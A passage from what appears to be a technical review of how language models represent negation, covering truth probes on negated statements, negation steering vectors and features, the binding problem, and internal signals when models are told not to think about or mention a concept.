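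Ettinger's test of BERT has the same limitation. BERT gives "bird" a much higher probability than "tree" after the word "robin", so a score of 0 percent on the negated sentences could occur whether negation had no effect or a sizeable one. The result shows that BERT's predictions were poor, but it doesn't show what the activations contained.

Interventions give stronger evidence, because they can show that a correct result was available inside a model that answered wrongly. Disabling the late attention heads is one example, and Yoon and colleagues provide another. For questions where the model had repeated its original answer, they doubled the changes that negation had caused in the neurons that promote alternatives. The model then gave a different answer in about 41 percent of these cases. In those cases the neurons must have responded to the negation, because doubling would have had no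 effect if there had been no change.

They then used the same idea to train the model. Write ℓ for the model's logits on the ordinary question and ℓ_neg for its logits on the negated one. The training target is

ℓ + β(ℓ_neg − ℓ), with β ≥ 1

At β = 1 this is what the model already produces for the negated question. Larger values amplify the effect of the "not" on the model. The method picks the smallest β that puts another answer ahead of the original by a sufficient margin, which is larger when the model was more confident. After training on one of the six benchmarks, the share of changed answers on the other five rose from 47 to 85 percent, and more than 97 percent of the new answers were of the right kind. Before training, the "not" therefore mostly moved the model towards sensible alternatives, but too weakly.

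A correct answer also doesn't show that the concept's signal has dropped everywhere. Yoon and colleagues found that negation mainly changed how much the heads attend to "Spain", not the information they can collect from it. "Spain" isn't the negated part of that question, so this case differs from "not feeling afraid", where the reading at the emotion word dropped. But it shows how a model can stop using information without erasing it. A probe for Madrid placed on the word "Spain" might give nearly the same reading for both questions, even when the model correctly answers "Paris" to the second.

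## Is negation stored separately from the concept it negates?

Researchers first encountered this question while trying to build lie detectors. They trained probes on a model's activations to distinguish true statements from false ones, and the probes often failed on statements containing "not".

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt one such detector on LLaMA 30B. Their probes were small neural networks that read the activation at the last word of a statement, in one of three late layers. After training on other subjects, the probes correctly classified 81 to 83 percent of statements about scientific facts, but only 37 to 41 percent of negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Adding the original scientific facts and negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated statements to between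 53 and 60 percent.

About half of the negated statements were true, so a probe whose output was unrelated to their truth would score around 50 percent. A score of 37 percent means the output still depended on whether the statement was true, but was wrong more often than right. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned some other property that accompanies truth in affirmative statements.

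Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, suggested that this property might be close association between the terms in a statement. "Paris" and "France" are closely associated even in "The city of Paris is not in France", so a probe that detects close association would do well on affirmative statements and get negated ones backwards. The probabilities that LLaMA-2-70B gave to statements about cities followed this pattern. Their correlation with truth was 0.85 for affirmative statements and −0.63 for negated ones.

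Marks and Tegmark also compared activations at the full stop across the layers of LLaMA-2-13B. In early layers, the direction from false to true for negated statements was opposite to that for affirmative statements. In later layers the two directions were at right angles, and later still they lined up. How likely the text is can't fully explain these results, because probes trained to separate likely text from unlikely text were poor at detecting truth in general, and worse than chance on some datasets.

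### Truth, and truth multiplied by polarity

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, proposed that two directions account for these failures. One separates true from false statements in general. The other also separates them, but it reverses when the statements are negated. They found both directions in several models, including Gemma-7B, LLaMA2-13B and LLaMA3-8B.

Let t be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let s be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Leaving out everything that doesn't depend on truth, the activation is

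h = tG + tsP

where G is the general direction and P is the one that depends on polarity. Suppose G = (1, 0) and P = (0, 2), so that P is twice as long. A researcher who trains a probe only on affirmative statements, by subtracting the average for false ones from the average for true ones, gets a vector that points along G + P = (1, 2).

| Statement | Activation | Score on (1, 2) | Score on (1, 0) |
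|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| Paris is in Japan (false) | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Japan (true) | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

The probe gets both affirmative statements right and both negated ones wrong. Training on all four statements would cancel P and leave only G, which gets all four right.

In general, when G and P are perpendicular, the score of a true negated statement on the affirmative probe is

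(G + P) · (G − P) = |G|² − |P|²

This expression is negative if P is longer, zero if the lengths are equal, and positive if G is longer. G + P and G − P are the truth directions for affirmative and negated statements, so the expression also gives the three stages that Marks and Tegmark saw, in which the two directions are first opposite, then at right angles, then aligned. Only the relative length of G and P has to change across the layers.

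*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) measured this change in Llama-3.1-8B by training a linear probe at every layer on affirmative statements about cities and testing it on negated ones. The score is AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one. From layer 4 to layer 10, the AUROC on negated statements was about 0, which means the probe almost always ranked the false statement higher. On affirmative statements, it was almost perfect by layer 8. In the middle layers, probes trained the same way worked well on both kinds of statement.

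Poulis and colleagues also measured how much of the truth-related variation each direction explained. At layer 7, P explained about 38 percent and G about 9 percent. Variation grows with the square of length, so P was roughly twice as long as G, as in the table. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed, each explained about 33 percent, and in later layers G explained more than P. Poulis and colleagues therefore think that the two-direction picture describes a stage in the model's processing rather than a universal property of truth directions.

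Their description of the early probes as mainly capturing polarity can't be quite right, because all the training statements were affirmative and a probe that read only polarity would have given them the same score. P tracks the product ts, which is 1 when the statement would be true without any "not" and −1 when it would be false. "Paris is not in France" scores high on P because Paris is in France. In early layers, the model seems to have matched the city to the country without yet applying the "not" to the result. The claim and its negation are separate at this stage, and the model combines them over the next few layers.

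This account doesn't fully explain the earlier results. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes failed in layers 52 to 60 of a 60-layer model, well after G should have become dominant. Their scientific facts were harder than the locations of cities, and their probes read the last word instead of the full stop. Marks and Tegmark found that the representation at the last word could sometimes reflect the word itself more than the truth of the sentence. Either difference might have contributed to the failure. The wording around a statement also matters, since Poulis and colleagues found that probes trained on bare statements transferred poorly to prompts containing the question "Is the following correct?"

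A probe's failure on negated statements is therefore weak evidence about what the model represents. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) makes the more general point that a probe may fail to generalise even when a general direction exists, because training didn't find it. In the table, (1, 0) is available throughout, but a researcher with only affirmative examples has no reason to choose it over (1, 2).

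The reverse mistake is also possible. In an online discussion of *Truth is Universal*, a reader asked whether G might itself be a mixture of narrower features, such as one that would reverse on French text. The reply acknowledged that ruling this out would require testing every kind of text, but noted that G had worked on new topics, new types of statement and realistic lies.

Language models may not represent even "true" and "false" as exact opposites. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) trained separate probes for the two across 16 models. The cosine similarity between the probes' directions was closer to zero than the value of about −1 expected for exact opposites, especially for the probes that generalised better, so a low score for "true" doesn't imply a high score for "false".

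### A direction that adds or removes "not"

Truth probes detect negation only through its effect on whether a sentence is true. Nguyen and colleagues looked for a representation of negation itself. If a model represents "She is not happy" as "She is happy" plus a general component for "not", a single vector should be able to negate sentences on any topic.

They used a language model to write 350 pairs of short sentences in each of English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese. An English example is "We will finish the chapter tonight" and "We will not finish the chapter tonight". The English sentences all use "be" or a verb like "will" or "can", because negating "She likes it" would also add "does" and change "likes". From 150 pairs in each language, they computed a concept vector by the recipe given earlier, with the negated sentences on the plus side:

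d = mean(h_neg) − mean(h_pos)

They used another 100 pairs to choose settings and the last 100 for testing. No verb or adjective appeared in more than one of these groups.

They then asked six models to translate the test sentences. During translation, they added a multiple of d to every token of the source sentence at a single layer to insert a negation, or subtracted it to remove one. A translation counted as a success only if it had the intended polarity, was in the right language, and kept the rest of the content recognisably the same. They included only sentences that the model had translated with the correct polarity beforehand.

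| Model | English, added | English, removed | Lowest of four languages, added | Lowest of four languages, removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 86.9% | 77.0% | 65.0% | 77.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 98.0% | 88.0% | 83.0% | 88.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 99.0% | 95.0% | 84.0% | 95.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.9% | 92.7% | 60.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 98.0% | 93.0% | 95.0% | 93.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.9% | 91.0% | 86.0% | 74.5% |

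Random vectors of the same length typically added no negations and removed at most 8 percent. A random disturbance can apparently make a model drop a "not", but adding one requires a specific direction.

The direction found in one language also worked in the others. The English direction added negation in 48 to 100 percent of cases and removed it in 77 to 99 percent, depending on the model and language. For three of the models, Nguyen and colleagues also tested it in Russian, Hindi, Arabic and Indonesian, which they had not used to find the direction or choose settings, and it succeeded at least 85 percent of the time.

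The directions from different languages had cosine similarities between 0.48 and 0.82, so they overlap a good deal but aren't identical. One enormous entry in the vectors had initially raised the average to 0.96 or more for two of the Gemma models. That entry caused almost all of the apparent agreement, and setting it to zero barely affected the steering.

The vector also affects negation expressed without the word "not". The models translated 44 of the Chinese negations with words like "unwilling" or "dissatisfied". Subtracting the vector reversed the meaning in 68 percent of these cases, for example turning "We are unwilling to participate" into "We want to participate". But the Chinese sentences contained an explicit negation word, so the result doesn't show that subtracting the vector would remove a negation that the source only implies.

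This is good evidence that the models have a component for negation that doesn't depend on the particular concept. We can write the difference within each pair as N + rᵢ, where N is common to all pairs and rᵢ is specific to one verb or adjective. Averaging over 150 pairs largely cancels the rᵢ. The average works on verbs that weren't among the 150, so N must be enough for the later layers to produce a sensible negation. But a model could mark "not happy" with the general component and also represent something specific to unhappiness in rᵢ, which the averaging would hide.

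Probes could tell negated from affirmative sentences perfectly over a wide range of layers, but steering worked best in a narrower range, from the early to the middle layers. It may be less effective in later layers because the model has already used the general component to work out what the sentence means, including by constructing alternatives, a process Zhou and colleagues traced, so changing the component then would be too late.

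### Single features for negation

Nguyen and colleagues then used sparse autoencoders to look for individual features that were more active on negated sentences. For each of three models, they kept the feature that controlled polarity best. The table gives the tokens on which each feature was often active across 150 negated English sentences, and the success rates from steering with that feature alone.

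| Model and layer | Tokens with activity | Added | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, layer 4 | "not" 132 times, "the" 23, "cannot" 18 | 96.0% | 91.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 13 | full stop 83 times, "the" 19, "read" 5 | 83.8% | 91.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, layer 10 | "not" 132 times, full stop 107, "the" 37 | 97.0% | 95.0% |

The Gemma feature is active mainly on negation words. The Llama feature is active on later tokens in a negated sentence, such as the verb or the full stop, and the Qwen feature is active on both. On 150 affirmative sentences, these features were almost never active on the same tokens. The Gemma feature was less specific to negation in other languages. In Chinese, it was active 41 times on a word meaning roughly "very", which takes the negation word's place in affirmative sentences.

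The features might differ because they come from layers at different depths. At layer 4, little context has reached the later words, while by layer 13 information about the "not" has had more layers in which to spread. But the three features also come from three models and three separately trained dictionaries, and Nguyen and colleagues selected each for its effect on the output, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of depth. The difference still matters when choosing a feature as a detector, because two features that both deserve the label "negation" and steer equally well can be active at different words.

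*Decoding Logical Negation in Large Language Models* (Tariq, Cong and colleagues, 2026) found negation features in a larger model, Gemma-2-27B. The test sentences used made-up words, so the model couldn't rely on what it had learned about real ones. A small set of features at layer 10 responded to "no", "never", "fail" and the prefix "un-", and changing these features inverted the model's logical state. Nguyen and colleagues had left out forms like "un-" and "fail", so this result extends theirs from the word "not" to a broader idea of negation.

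When Tariq and colleagues removed features in earlier layers, the later representations weakened by about 40 percent, which suggests that they depend partly on those features. GPT-2 Small did little better than chance on the researchers' logic task. This is compatible with the negation mechanism that Tigges and colleagues found in the same model, since reversing the sentiment of a familiar word like "fail" is much easier than reasoning about an unfamiliar word.

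### Which word does the "not" belong to?

A separate component for negation creates a new difficulty. Consider "She is deceptive, not angry" and "She is angry, not deceptive". Let the features for "deceptive", "angry" and "not" be

D = (1, 0, 0), A = (0, 1, 0), N = (0, 0, 1)

If the model represents a sentence by adding up its features, the first sentence is D + A + N = (1, 1, 1) and the second is A + D + N = (1, 1, 1). These vectors are identical, so no probe could distinguish the two sentences.

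This is a case of the binding problem. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, illustrate it with a duck sitting on a capybara. Adding a duck vector to a capybara vector represents a scene with both animals, but the sum is the same if the capybara sits on the duck. The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that neural networks are inherently limited in representing such relations. Language models can distinguish many sentences that differ only in such relations, so they must do something other than add up features in one place. Researchers have proposed several explanations.

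The model could store the negation at the word it applies to. The activations at the two adjectives would then be as follows.

| Sentence | At "deceptive" | At "angry" |
|---|---|---|
| She is deceptive, not angry | D = (1, 0, 0) | A + N = (0, 1, 1) |
| She is angry, not deceptive | D + N = (1, 0, 1) | A = (0, 1, 0) |

The two sentences now differ, but only when their tokens are read separately. The average of the two activations is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) in both rows. A probe with weights D − N = (1, 0, −1) scores the tokens 1 and −1 in the first row and 0 and 0 in the second. Its average score is therefore 0 for both sentences, but its maximum is 1 for the first and 0 for the second. Whether a probe's pooled score preserves the binding can therefore depend on the pooling method.

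Some of the mechanisms described earlier fit this proposal. Tigges and colleagues found a head that attends from "hesitate" back to "not", and Zhou and colleagues could detect the negation at the negated word by layer 4. But their prompts contained nothing else to negate, so the mark might only record that "not" appeared earlier, as the Llama feature that is active on full stops seems to do. A sentence such as "She is not angry but deceptive" would be more informative, because the mark should appear at "angry" and be gone by "deceptive".

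Wattenberg and Viégas also discuss a related idea, in which the model marks two tokens as belonging together by giving them a shared label. The label works like a reference number and has no meaning of its own, so a researcher looking only for directions with a recognisable meaning would overlook it.

**Role-specific directions.** A model could instead use different directions for the same concept depending on its role. Wattenberg and Viégas write the general form as

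r = Ax + By

where x and y are two items and the matrices A and B move them into different sets of directions. Suppose A is for affirmed properties and B for negated ones, and the four entries stand for "deceptive" affirmed, "angry" affirmed, "deceptive" negated and "angry" negated. Then "deceptive, not angry" is (1, 0, 0, 1) and "angry, not deceptive" is (0, 1, 1, 0). One vector is enough to hold the whole relation. The directions don't need entries of their own, since random matrices in a large space give directions that are nearly perpendicular, although more directions also mean more interference.

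If models work this way, a sparse autoencoder should find two separate features for deception, one for when it is affirmed and one for when it is negated. Wattenberg and Viégas call these echo features. They consider it an open question whether real networks have them, but note that attention layers perform an operation similar to the formula, because each head applies its own matrix to the information it moves.

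The steering results are some evidence against this as a complete account of the layers where Nguyen and colleagues intervened. Under the scheme above, negating "deceptive" requires adding (−1, 0, 1, 0), and negating "angry" requires adding (0, −1, 0, 1). Doubling the average of these and adding it to an affirmed "deceptive" gives (0, −1, 1, 1), which negates "deceptive" but also brings in a negated "angry". An average over 150 verbs and adjectives would contain a little of each and almost nothing that applies to a new word. But the average worked very well on new words and left the rest of the sentence recognisable. So negation must have a component that is shared across concepts, at least in those layers. Later layers could still use it to build role-specific representations.

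**Products of features.** Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, argue for a scheme in which the model multiplies each item, or filler, by a vector for its role and adds up the results:

h = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …

The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every entry of one vector by every entry of the other, which gives a grid of numbers. Let "deceptive" be (1, 0) and "angry" be (0, 1). For the roles, let affirmed be (1, 1) and negated be (1, −1). The sums are then

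| | "Deceptive, not angry" | "Angry, not deceptive" |
|---|---|---|
| Row for "deceptive" | (1, 1) | (1, −1) |
| Row for "angry" | (1, −1) | (1, 1) |

The first number in each row is 1 in both sentences, because both mention both properties. The second number gives that property's status. This is the same as storing topic and status separately, except that each concept now has its own status. Multiplying the grid by the vector (0.5, −0.5) shows which property the sentence negates, because the vector's dot product is 1 with the negated role and 0 with the affirmed one. The result is (0, 1), or "angry", for the first sentence and (1, 0), or "deceptive", for the second.

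Zhang and McCoy tested how well products of this kind can reproduce real activations. In small networks trained to copy or reverse sequences of six numbers, the products accounted for about 94 percent of the variation. When they replaced the real activations with these reconstructions, the networks still gave the right output 99.97 percent of the time. For language models, they used sentences such as "The linguist will see the chef", with the subject, verb and object as roles, and reconstructed the activation at the full stop. The reconstructions accounted for over 60 percent of the variation in each of three large language models and over 90 percent in each of three models designed to represent whole sentences. Probes at the full stop could also identify the subject and the object, so this one activation contains more than an unordered list of the words.

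These results support roles more clearly than they support multiplication. Multiplying by a fixed role is one particular choice of the matrix A or B, so role-specific directions without any product structure could fit the same activations at least as well. The roles were also grammatical, and none of Zhang and McCoy's sentences contained "not", so the results don't show that "affirmed" and "negated" work like "subject" and "object".

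The truth probes supply some evidence on negation itself, because linear probes in the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B work on both affirmative and negated statements. A statement's truth depends on the product of the truth of the claim without "not" and the polarity s, each coded as 1 or −1. If the model only added a feature for the claim to a feature for polarity, no linear probe could work on both kinds of statement, since no weighted sum is high whenever the two values match and low whenever they differ. By the middle layers, the model must therefore have combined the "not" with the claim in some way that goes beyond addition. Since each statement contains only one claim, however, these probes can't show that a model would attach the "not" to the right one of two.

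### What steering shows about binding

The short sentences used by Nguyen and colleagues have the same limitation. Each has a single clause with one verb or adjective to negate. The researchers added the direction to every token, and the direction itself contains no information about where the negation belongs. If the model translates "He is happy with the price" as "He is not happy with the price", it has put the negation in the only sensible place.

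Their longer sentences are more informative. These came from a standard translation dataset, had up to 30 words, and often contained more than one clause. The researchers intervened only on the tokens of the main clause, using the English direction. This added a negation to the main clause in 91 to 95 percent of cases in Gemma-3-4B and 58 to 86 percent in Llama-3.1-8B, depending on the language. Human raters were somewhat stricter than the language model used to score these translations, so the true rates may be a little lower.

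This suggests that location matters and that a mark on a clause can determine what a model negates. But the judge recorded only the polarity of the main clause, so it could have missed a change in another clause. Nguyen and colleagues also didn't report what happens when the direction is added to a subordinate clause instead. If the main clause still changed, the apparent binding would be only a preference for negating main clauses.

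How well a direction steers a model also doesn't show how accurately it detects a concept. Marks and Tegmark tried to make LLaMA-2-13B label false statements as true by adding truth directions to its activations. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model labelled false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it did true ones. Of two directions trained on statements about cities, the one from a logistic probe scored 0.13 and the difference of averages scored 0.77, although they were about equally accurate as probes. A direction for likely text, which detected truth poorly, scored 0.70.

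Wattenberg and Viégas suggest that binding could cause such mismatches. Suppose a layer adds information about the previous token to the current one through a matrix A. A concept with vector v then appears as v when it belongs to the current token and as Av when it belongs to the previous one. A probe trained on final full stops would learn Av, because a full stop has no such content of its own. Steering might depend mostly on v, or on some mixture of the two. A negation direction read from the full stop may therefore reliably indicate that the sentence contained a "not" but have little effect when added at the verb.

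A direct test of binding would use a sentence with two adjectives that could be negated, such as "She is deceptive and angry". Adding the negation direction only at "angry" should produce a translation that means "deceptive but not angry", and adding it only at "deceptive" should produce the reverse. If both happened, the model would be binding negation by position, at least when the experimenter chooses the position. Testing whether the model puts the negation direction in the right place by itself would require natural sentences that contain the same words and differ only in which one the "not" applies to.

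## What happens inside a model told not to think about or mention something?

A prohibition such as "Do not mention deception" instructs a model about what to write next, unlike a negated statement such as "She did not deceive him". To obey it, the model needs some record of the concept, or a way to look it up, to tell which words to avoid. A prohibited concept might therefore keep a stronger signal than a denied one.

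People who try not to think about something, such as a white bear in the classic 1987 experiment, may think about it more as a result. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) describes one explanation, which is that checking for the unwanted thought brings it to mind.

Whether a model shows the same effect depends on the comparison. A prompt that forbids a concept nearly always names it too, so the name alone could explain why the signal is higher than after a prompt that never names the concept. Only a comparison with a prompt that names the concept without forbidding it can show that the prohibition itself raises the signal, and few experiments include both comparisons.

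### Thinking about aquariums while copying a sentence

Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, asked Claude models to write a neutral sentence. He also instructed the model either to think about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", while writing, or not to think about it. The model wrote the same sentence in both cases, so any difference in its activations on that sentence had to come from the instruction.

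Lindsey computed a concept vector for "aquariums" by taking the activation just before the model answered "Tell me about aquariums" and subtracting the average for other words, then measured the cosine similarity between this vector and the activations on the copied sentence. In Claude Opus 4.1, about two-thirds of the way through the layers, the similarity was high under "think" and slightly above zero under "don't think". Every Claude model in the experiment showed higher similarity under "think", but in most, the similarity under "don't think" was still above the baseline.

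The gap between the two conditions mostly appeared in the second half of the layers and narrowed towards the end. In recent models such as Opus 4.1, the signal fell back to the baseline by the final layer. In the older Claude 3 models it stayed above the baseline, which Lindsey compares to an impulse to say the word.

Some control prompts help separate prohibitions from negated statements. Lindsey replaced the instruction with "I often think about aquariums" or "I don't often think about aquariums". These statements also differ by a "not", but the gap between them was much smaller or disappeared. Promising the model a reward for thinking about the word, or threatening a punishment, worked about as well as a direct instruction. So the gap seems to depend on what the model is asked to do, and a "not" near the word isn't enough to produce it.

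Lindsey suggests that some attention heads may carry information about earlier words forward more or less indiscriminately, which would explain why a forbidden word leaves any trace. An instruction to think about the word could then mark it as worth more attention, and an instruction not to could mark it as worth less.

The leftover signal under "don't think" is harder to interpret because both prompts contained the word "aquariums". *Internal state control is a general property of LLMs* uses similarity with vectors for unrelated words as the baseline in its token-by-token plots, and apparently uses zero in its comparison across layers. Neither baseline shows what the aquariums signal would have been if the prompt had not mentioned aquariums.

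### A prompt that never names the concept

A replication in July 2026 added this missing condition by including a third prompt, alongside "think" and "don't think", that only asked the model to write the sentence. It used Lindsey's 50 words and 50 sentences and tested Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google with 62 layers.

The "think" signal again rose in the second half of the layers. The "don't think" signal was almost the same as when the prompt never named the concept. Any difference from that baseline was at most a tenth of the "think" signal's.

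The size of the "think" effect depended heavily on how it was measured. With concept vectors, the effect was real but small compared with the spread among unrelated words. Lindsey's recipe for the vectors also worked poorly on Gemma, because the vectors barely distinguished texts about the concept from unrelated texts unless the concept was named. Vectors built from the activations at the word for the concept worked better, and both kinds showed an effect in the same direction. Sparse autoencoder features chosen for each concept were active under "think" and almost never under "don't think", but the automatic selection of features wasn't reliable enough to give overall figures.

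The third instrument was a natural language autoencoder, a model trained to turn a single activation into a written description. For the word "blood" and the sentence "They watched the sunset from the rooftop", one description under the "think" prompt mentioned "a crimson stain". Under the other two prompts, the description of the same token referred to a sentence-completion exercise or a grammar lesson. A language model then scored each description from 0 to 100 for how clearly it referred to the concept, across 8 concepts and 16 sentences.

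| Prompt | Average over tokens | Average of the highest score in each sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Think about it | 54.4 | 91.4 |
| Don't think about it | 1.2 | 10.3 |
| Never named | 0.04 | 0.2 |

Decoders of this kind can invent details, but that can't easily explain such a large difference. The copied text was the same in all three conditions, so invention should have been about equally likely in each. The second column shows that "don't think" occasionally leaves traces on single tokens.

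Gemma failed to copy the sentence exactly in 712 of the 2,500 "think" runs, mostly by working the concept into it. The analysis excluded all of these runs. They plausibly had the strongest signal, so the figures may understate the effect of "think".

Only 4 of the 2,500 "don't think" runs failed. In each, the sentence to be copied contained the forbidden concept, and the model reworded the sentence to avoid it. When told not to think about snow, it changed "covered with snow" to "covered with white". When the concept was bread, it replaced "Fresh bread was baking in the oven" with "Warm material was progressing within the heated compartment". The model must therefore have kept the prohibition available, even though the concept's signal is close to zero in most other sentences. It may store the prohibition at the tokens of the instruction and retrieve it only when the forbidden word is about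 to come up.

Another possibility is that the model represents "bread is forbidden" in a different direction from "bread is the topic", as a reader suggested in a discussion of *Measuring Activation Control in LLMs*. A vector built from texts about bread could miss the first, just as an emotion vector could miss a denial.

### Where in the sentence the signal appears

Lindsey saw no obvious pattern to which tokens carried the concept. In Gemma, the signal was strongest where the concept could plausibly be the next word. For example, "blood" could follow "They watched the" but not "They watched the sunset". The signal was therefore high on words like "the", "of" and "in", where it also differed most between the "think" and "don't think" instructions.

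Given this, the "think" signal looks more like a tendency to say the word, which other parts of the model suppress, than like quiet contemplation. The high rate of copying errors under "think" fits this interpretation. If so, a ban on a word unrelated to the sentence may be easy to follow because the model already had little tendency to say it.

*Measuring Activation Control in LLMs* found a similar pattern on average across 20 models, with the strongest readings on punctuation and words like "the". It offers another explanation, that the copying task already takes up much of the activation at nouns and verbs, leaving more room at less informative tokens. Comparing equally uninformative tokens, some where the concept could come next and some where it couldn't, would help decide between the two explanations.

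Models other than Gemma also show a near-zero result for "don't think". The same experiment covered 25 open models with 4 to 744 billion parameters. In almost all of them, an instruction not to think about a concept left the concept's signal at the level of a prompt without any such instruction. *Internal state control is a general property of LLMs* tested 14 open models, the smallest with about 0.3 billion parameters, and found readings near its baseline, though often slightly above. The gap between "think" and "don't think" showed no clear trend with size. Since even tiny models show this gap, a simple attention mechanism like the one Lindsey described seems more likely than sophisticated self-control.

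### Probes that read the prohibition itself

A very different result comes from Ramnauth and Scassellati, in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*. Their 17 concepts ranged from white bears to weapons, fraud and self-harm. They combined these with 136 short writing tasks, such as "Describe an arctic environment", in five versions:

| Condition | What the prompt adds |
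|---|---|
| Absent | Nothing |
| Mentioned | "Include white bear in the description." |
| Directly prohibited | "Do not mention white bear." |
| Indirectly prohibited | "Do not mention or allude to a large white mammal living in arctic regions." |
| Unrelated prohibition | "Do not mention flowers." |

The "mentioned" prompt is a request to write about the concept, and in that respect it resembles Lindsey's "think" prompt more than a mere mention.

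They trained linear probes on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B for ordinary sentences, with positive examples like "The white bear walked across the frozen landscape". They used the probe's output as the signal for each prompt. When they pooled only the tokens associated with the concept, the averages at selected layers were as follows.

| Layer | Absent | Directly prohibited | Mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
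| 0 | 0.219 | 0.802 | 0.802 |
| 4 | 0.073 | 0.883 | 0.873 |
| 12 | 0.140 | 0.830 | 0.903 |
| 20 | 0.237 | 0.863 | 0.901 |
| 32 | 0.258 | 0.846 | 0.870 |

From the middle layers on, mentioned concepts scored highest, prohibited ones slightly lower, and absent ones far lower. Ramnauth and Scassellati conclude that prohibited concepts remain highly recoverable, but that the strict white bear effect, in which prohibiting a concept makes it more active than mentioning it does, didn't consistently appear.

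The first row suggests a simpler reason for the high scores, which is that the prompt contains the word "bear". Layer 0 is the model's input, before any attention, so the vector for "bear" can't contain information about "not", and the probe gives it 0.802 in both conditions. Later layers lower the prohibited score only slightly relative to the mentioned one. Most of the difference between "prohibited" and "absent" is therefore present before the model processes the instruction.

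Pooling over all tokens gave similar results, with layer 1 scores of 0.792 for prohibited concepts, 0.761 for mentioned ones and 0.160 for absent ones. Using only the last token gave different results, with layer 3 scores of 0.667 for direct prohibitions, 0.366 for mentioned concepts and 0.389 for absent ones. The signal for prohibited concepts then faded in deeper layers, while the signal for mentioned ones stayed high.

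Ramnauth and Scassellati suggest that the prohibition briefly makes the concept more accessible while the model parses the instruction, and that later layers weaken it again. But the prompt that mentioned the concept without prohibiting it scored no higher than a prompt that left it out. The wording of a prohibition may therefore have raised the probe's output regardless of the concept. Running the white bear probe on the last token of "Do not mention flowers" would test this.

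### Attention and small changes in the output

Ramnauth and Scassellati also measured how much attention the model paid to the words naming the concept. On average, it paid slightly less when told to avoid the concept (about 0.010) than when the concept was mentioned without a prohibition (0.0119). The 0.010 is inferred from their detailed results, which give the average for mentioned concepts and a difference of 0.0019. Their text gives 0.001 for prohibited concepts, which is inconsistent with the 0.012 for mentioned concepts and the difference of 0.002 that it also reports.

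A few heads behaved differently. The largest difference was in a head in layer 14, whose attention to the concept's name was 0.068 higher when the prompt prohibited the concept than when it only mentioned it. Its attention was also 0.053 higher than when the prompt prohibited something else, although that comparison rests on only seven pairs. The head could be detecting the forbidden concept, but its attention pattern alone doesn't show what it contributes to the output.

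A prohibited concept that influences the model might leave traces in its output. Ramnauth and Scassellati found that outputs avoiding the term "self-harm", for example, often discussed crisis management and safety planning. They scored how similar in meaning each output was to the relevant concept. The average similarity was 0.275 when the prompt didn't contain the concept, 0.284 when it prohibited the concept, and 0.395 when it requested the concept. In matched pairs, outputs were 0.012 closer to the concept when the prompt prohibited it than when the prompt didn't contain it, a small but statistically significant difference.

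The fifth condition, an unrelated prohibition, weakens the case that this increase came from the forbidden concept. The average similarity in that condition was 0.299. Telling the model not to mention flowers moved its description of the Arctic closer to white bears than telling it not to mention white bears did. This is partly because 12.3 percent of the outputs with the unrelated prohibition named the concept, but 10 percent of the outputs without any prohibition did too. The increase over the absent condition may therefore come from adding any prohibition to the prompt.

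The researchers excluded outputs that named a directly prohibited concept, so the reported rate of 0 percent doesn't show how often the model named it. They had 408 outputs in each unrestricted condition but only 375 under direct prohibition. If the missing 33 were excluded for naming the concept, the model broke the rule about 8 percent of the time.

### Does the place of the reading explain the disagreement?

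In the Gemma replication, a prohibited concept looked almost like an absent one, while in the probe results it looked almost like a requested one. The most obvious difference is that the replication used readings only from the sentence the model wrote, which contained neither the concept nor the instruction, while the probes used readings from the prompt, including the tokens that name the concept. The readings pooled over concept tokens must have come from the prompt, because the outputs kept in the prohibited condition never named the concept.

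Both results could then be true of the same run, with the signal high at "white bear" in the instruction and near zero in the response. The emotion readings in Claude similarly differed between the user's message and the start of the reply.

The indirect prohibitions look like a counterexample, because they never name the concept. Averaged across layers, with pooling over all tokens, they still scored well above the absent prompts in three models:

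| Model | Absent | Indirectly prohibited | Mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.138 | 0.553 | 0.772 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.088 | 0.459 | 0.550 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.131 | 0.537 | 0.708 |

So the concept's name can't fully explain the probe scores. But the prompt still describes a white bear as "a large white mammal living in arctic regions", and a good probe for white bears should respond to that description with or without "Do not mention". The signal could therefore still come from the prompt. Applying the probe only to the responses to these indirect prohibitions would test this. If the signal stayed high there, the choice of where to apply the probe couldn't explain the disagreement.

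Stronger evidence against this explanation comes from Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They also had Claude models copy an unrelated sentence and read only the copied tokens. Yet "don't think" produced a strong signal. Their instrument, the Jacobian lens, estimates which words an activation would on average make the model more likely to say, now or later. For each layer ℓ, it averages the effect of a small change in the activation h on the final activation at the same or a later token:

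J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

The average covers many positions in 1,000 texts. The lens multiplies an activation by J_ℓ, then converts the result to word scores the way the model normally converts its final activations. The logit lens described earlier is the special case in which J_ℓ leaves the activation unchanged, and it works less well in early layers.

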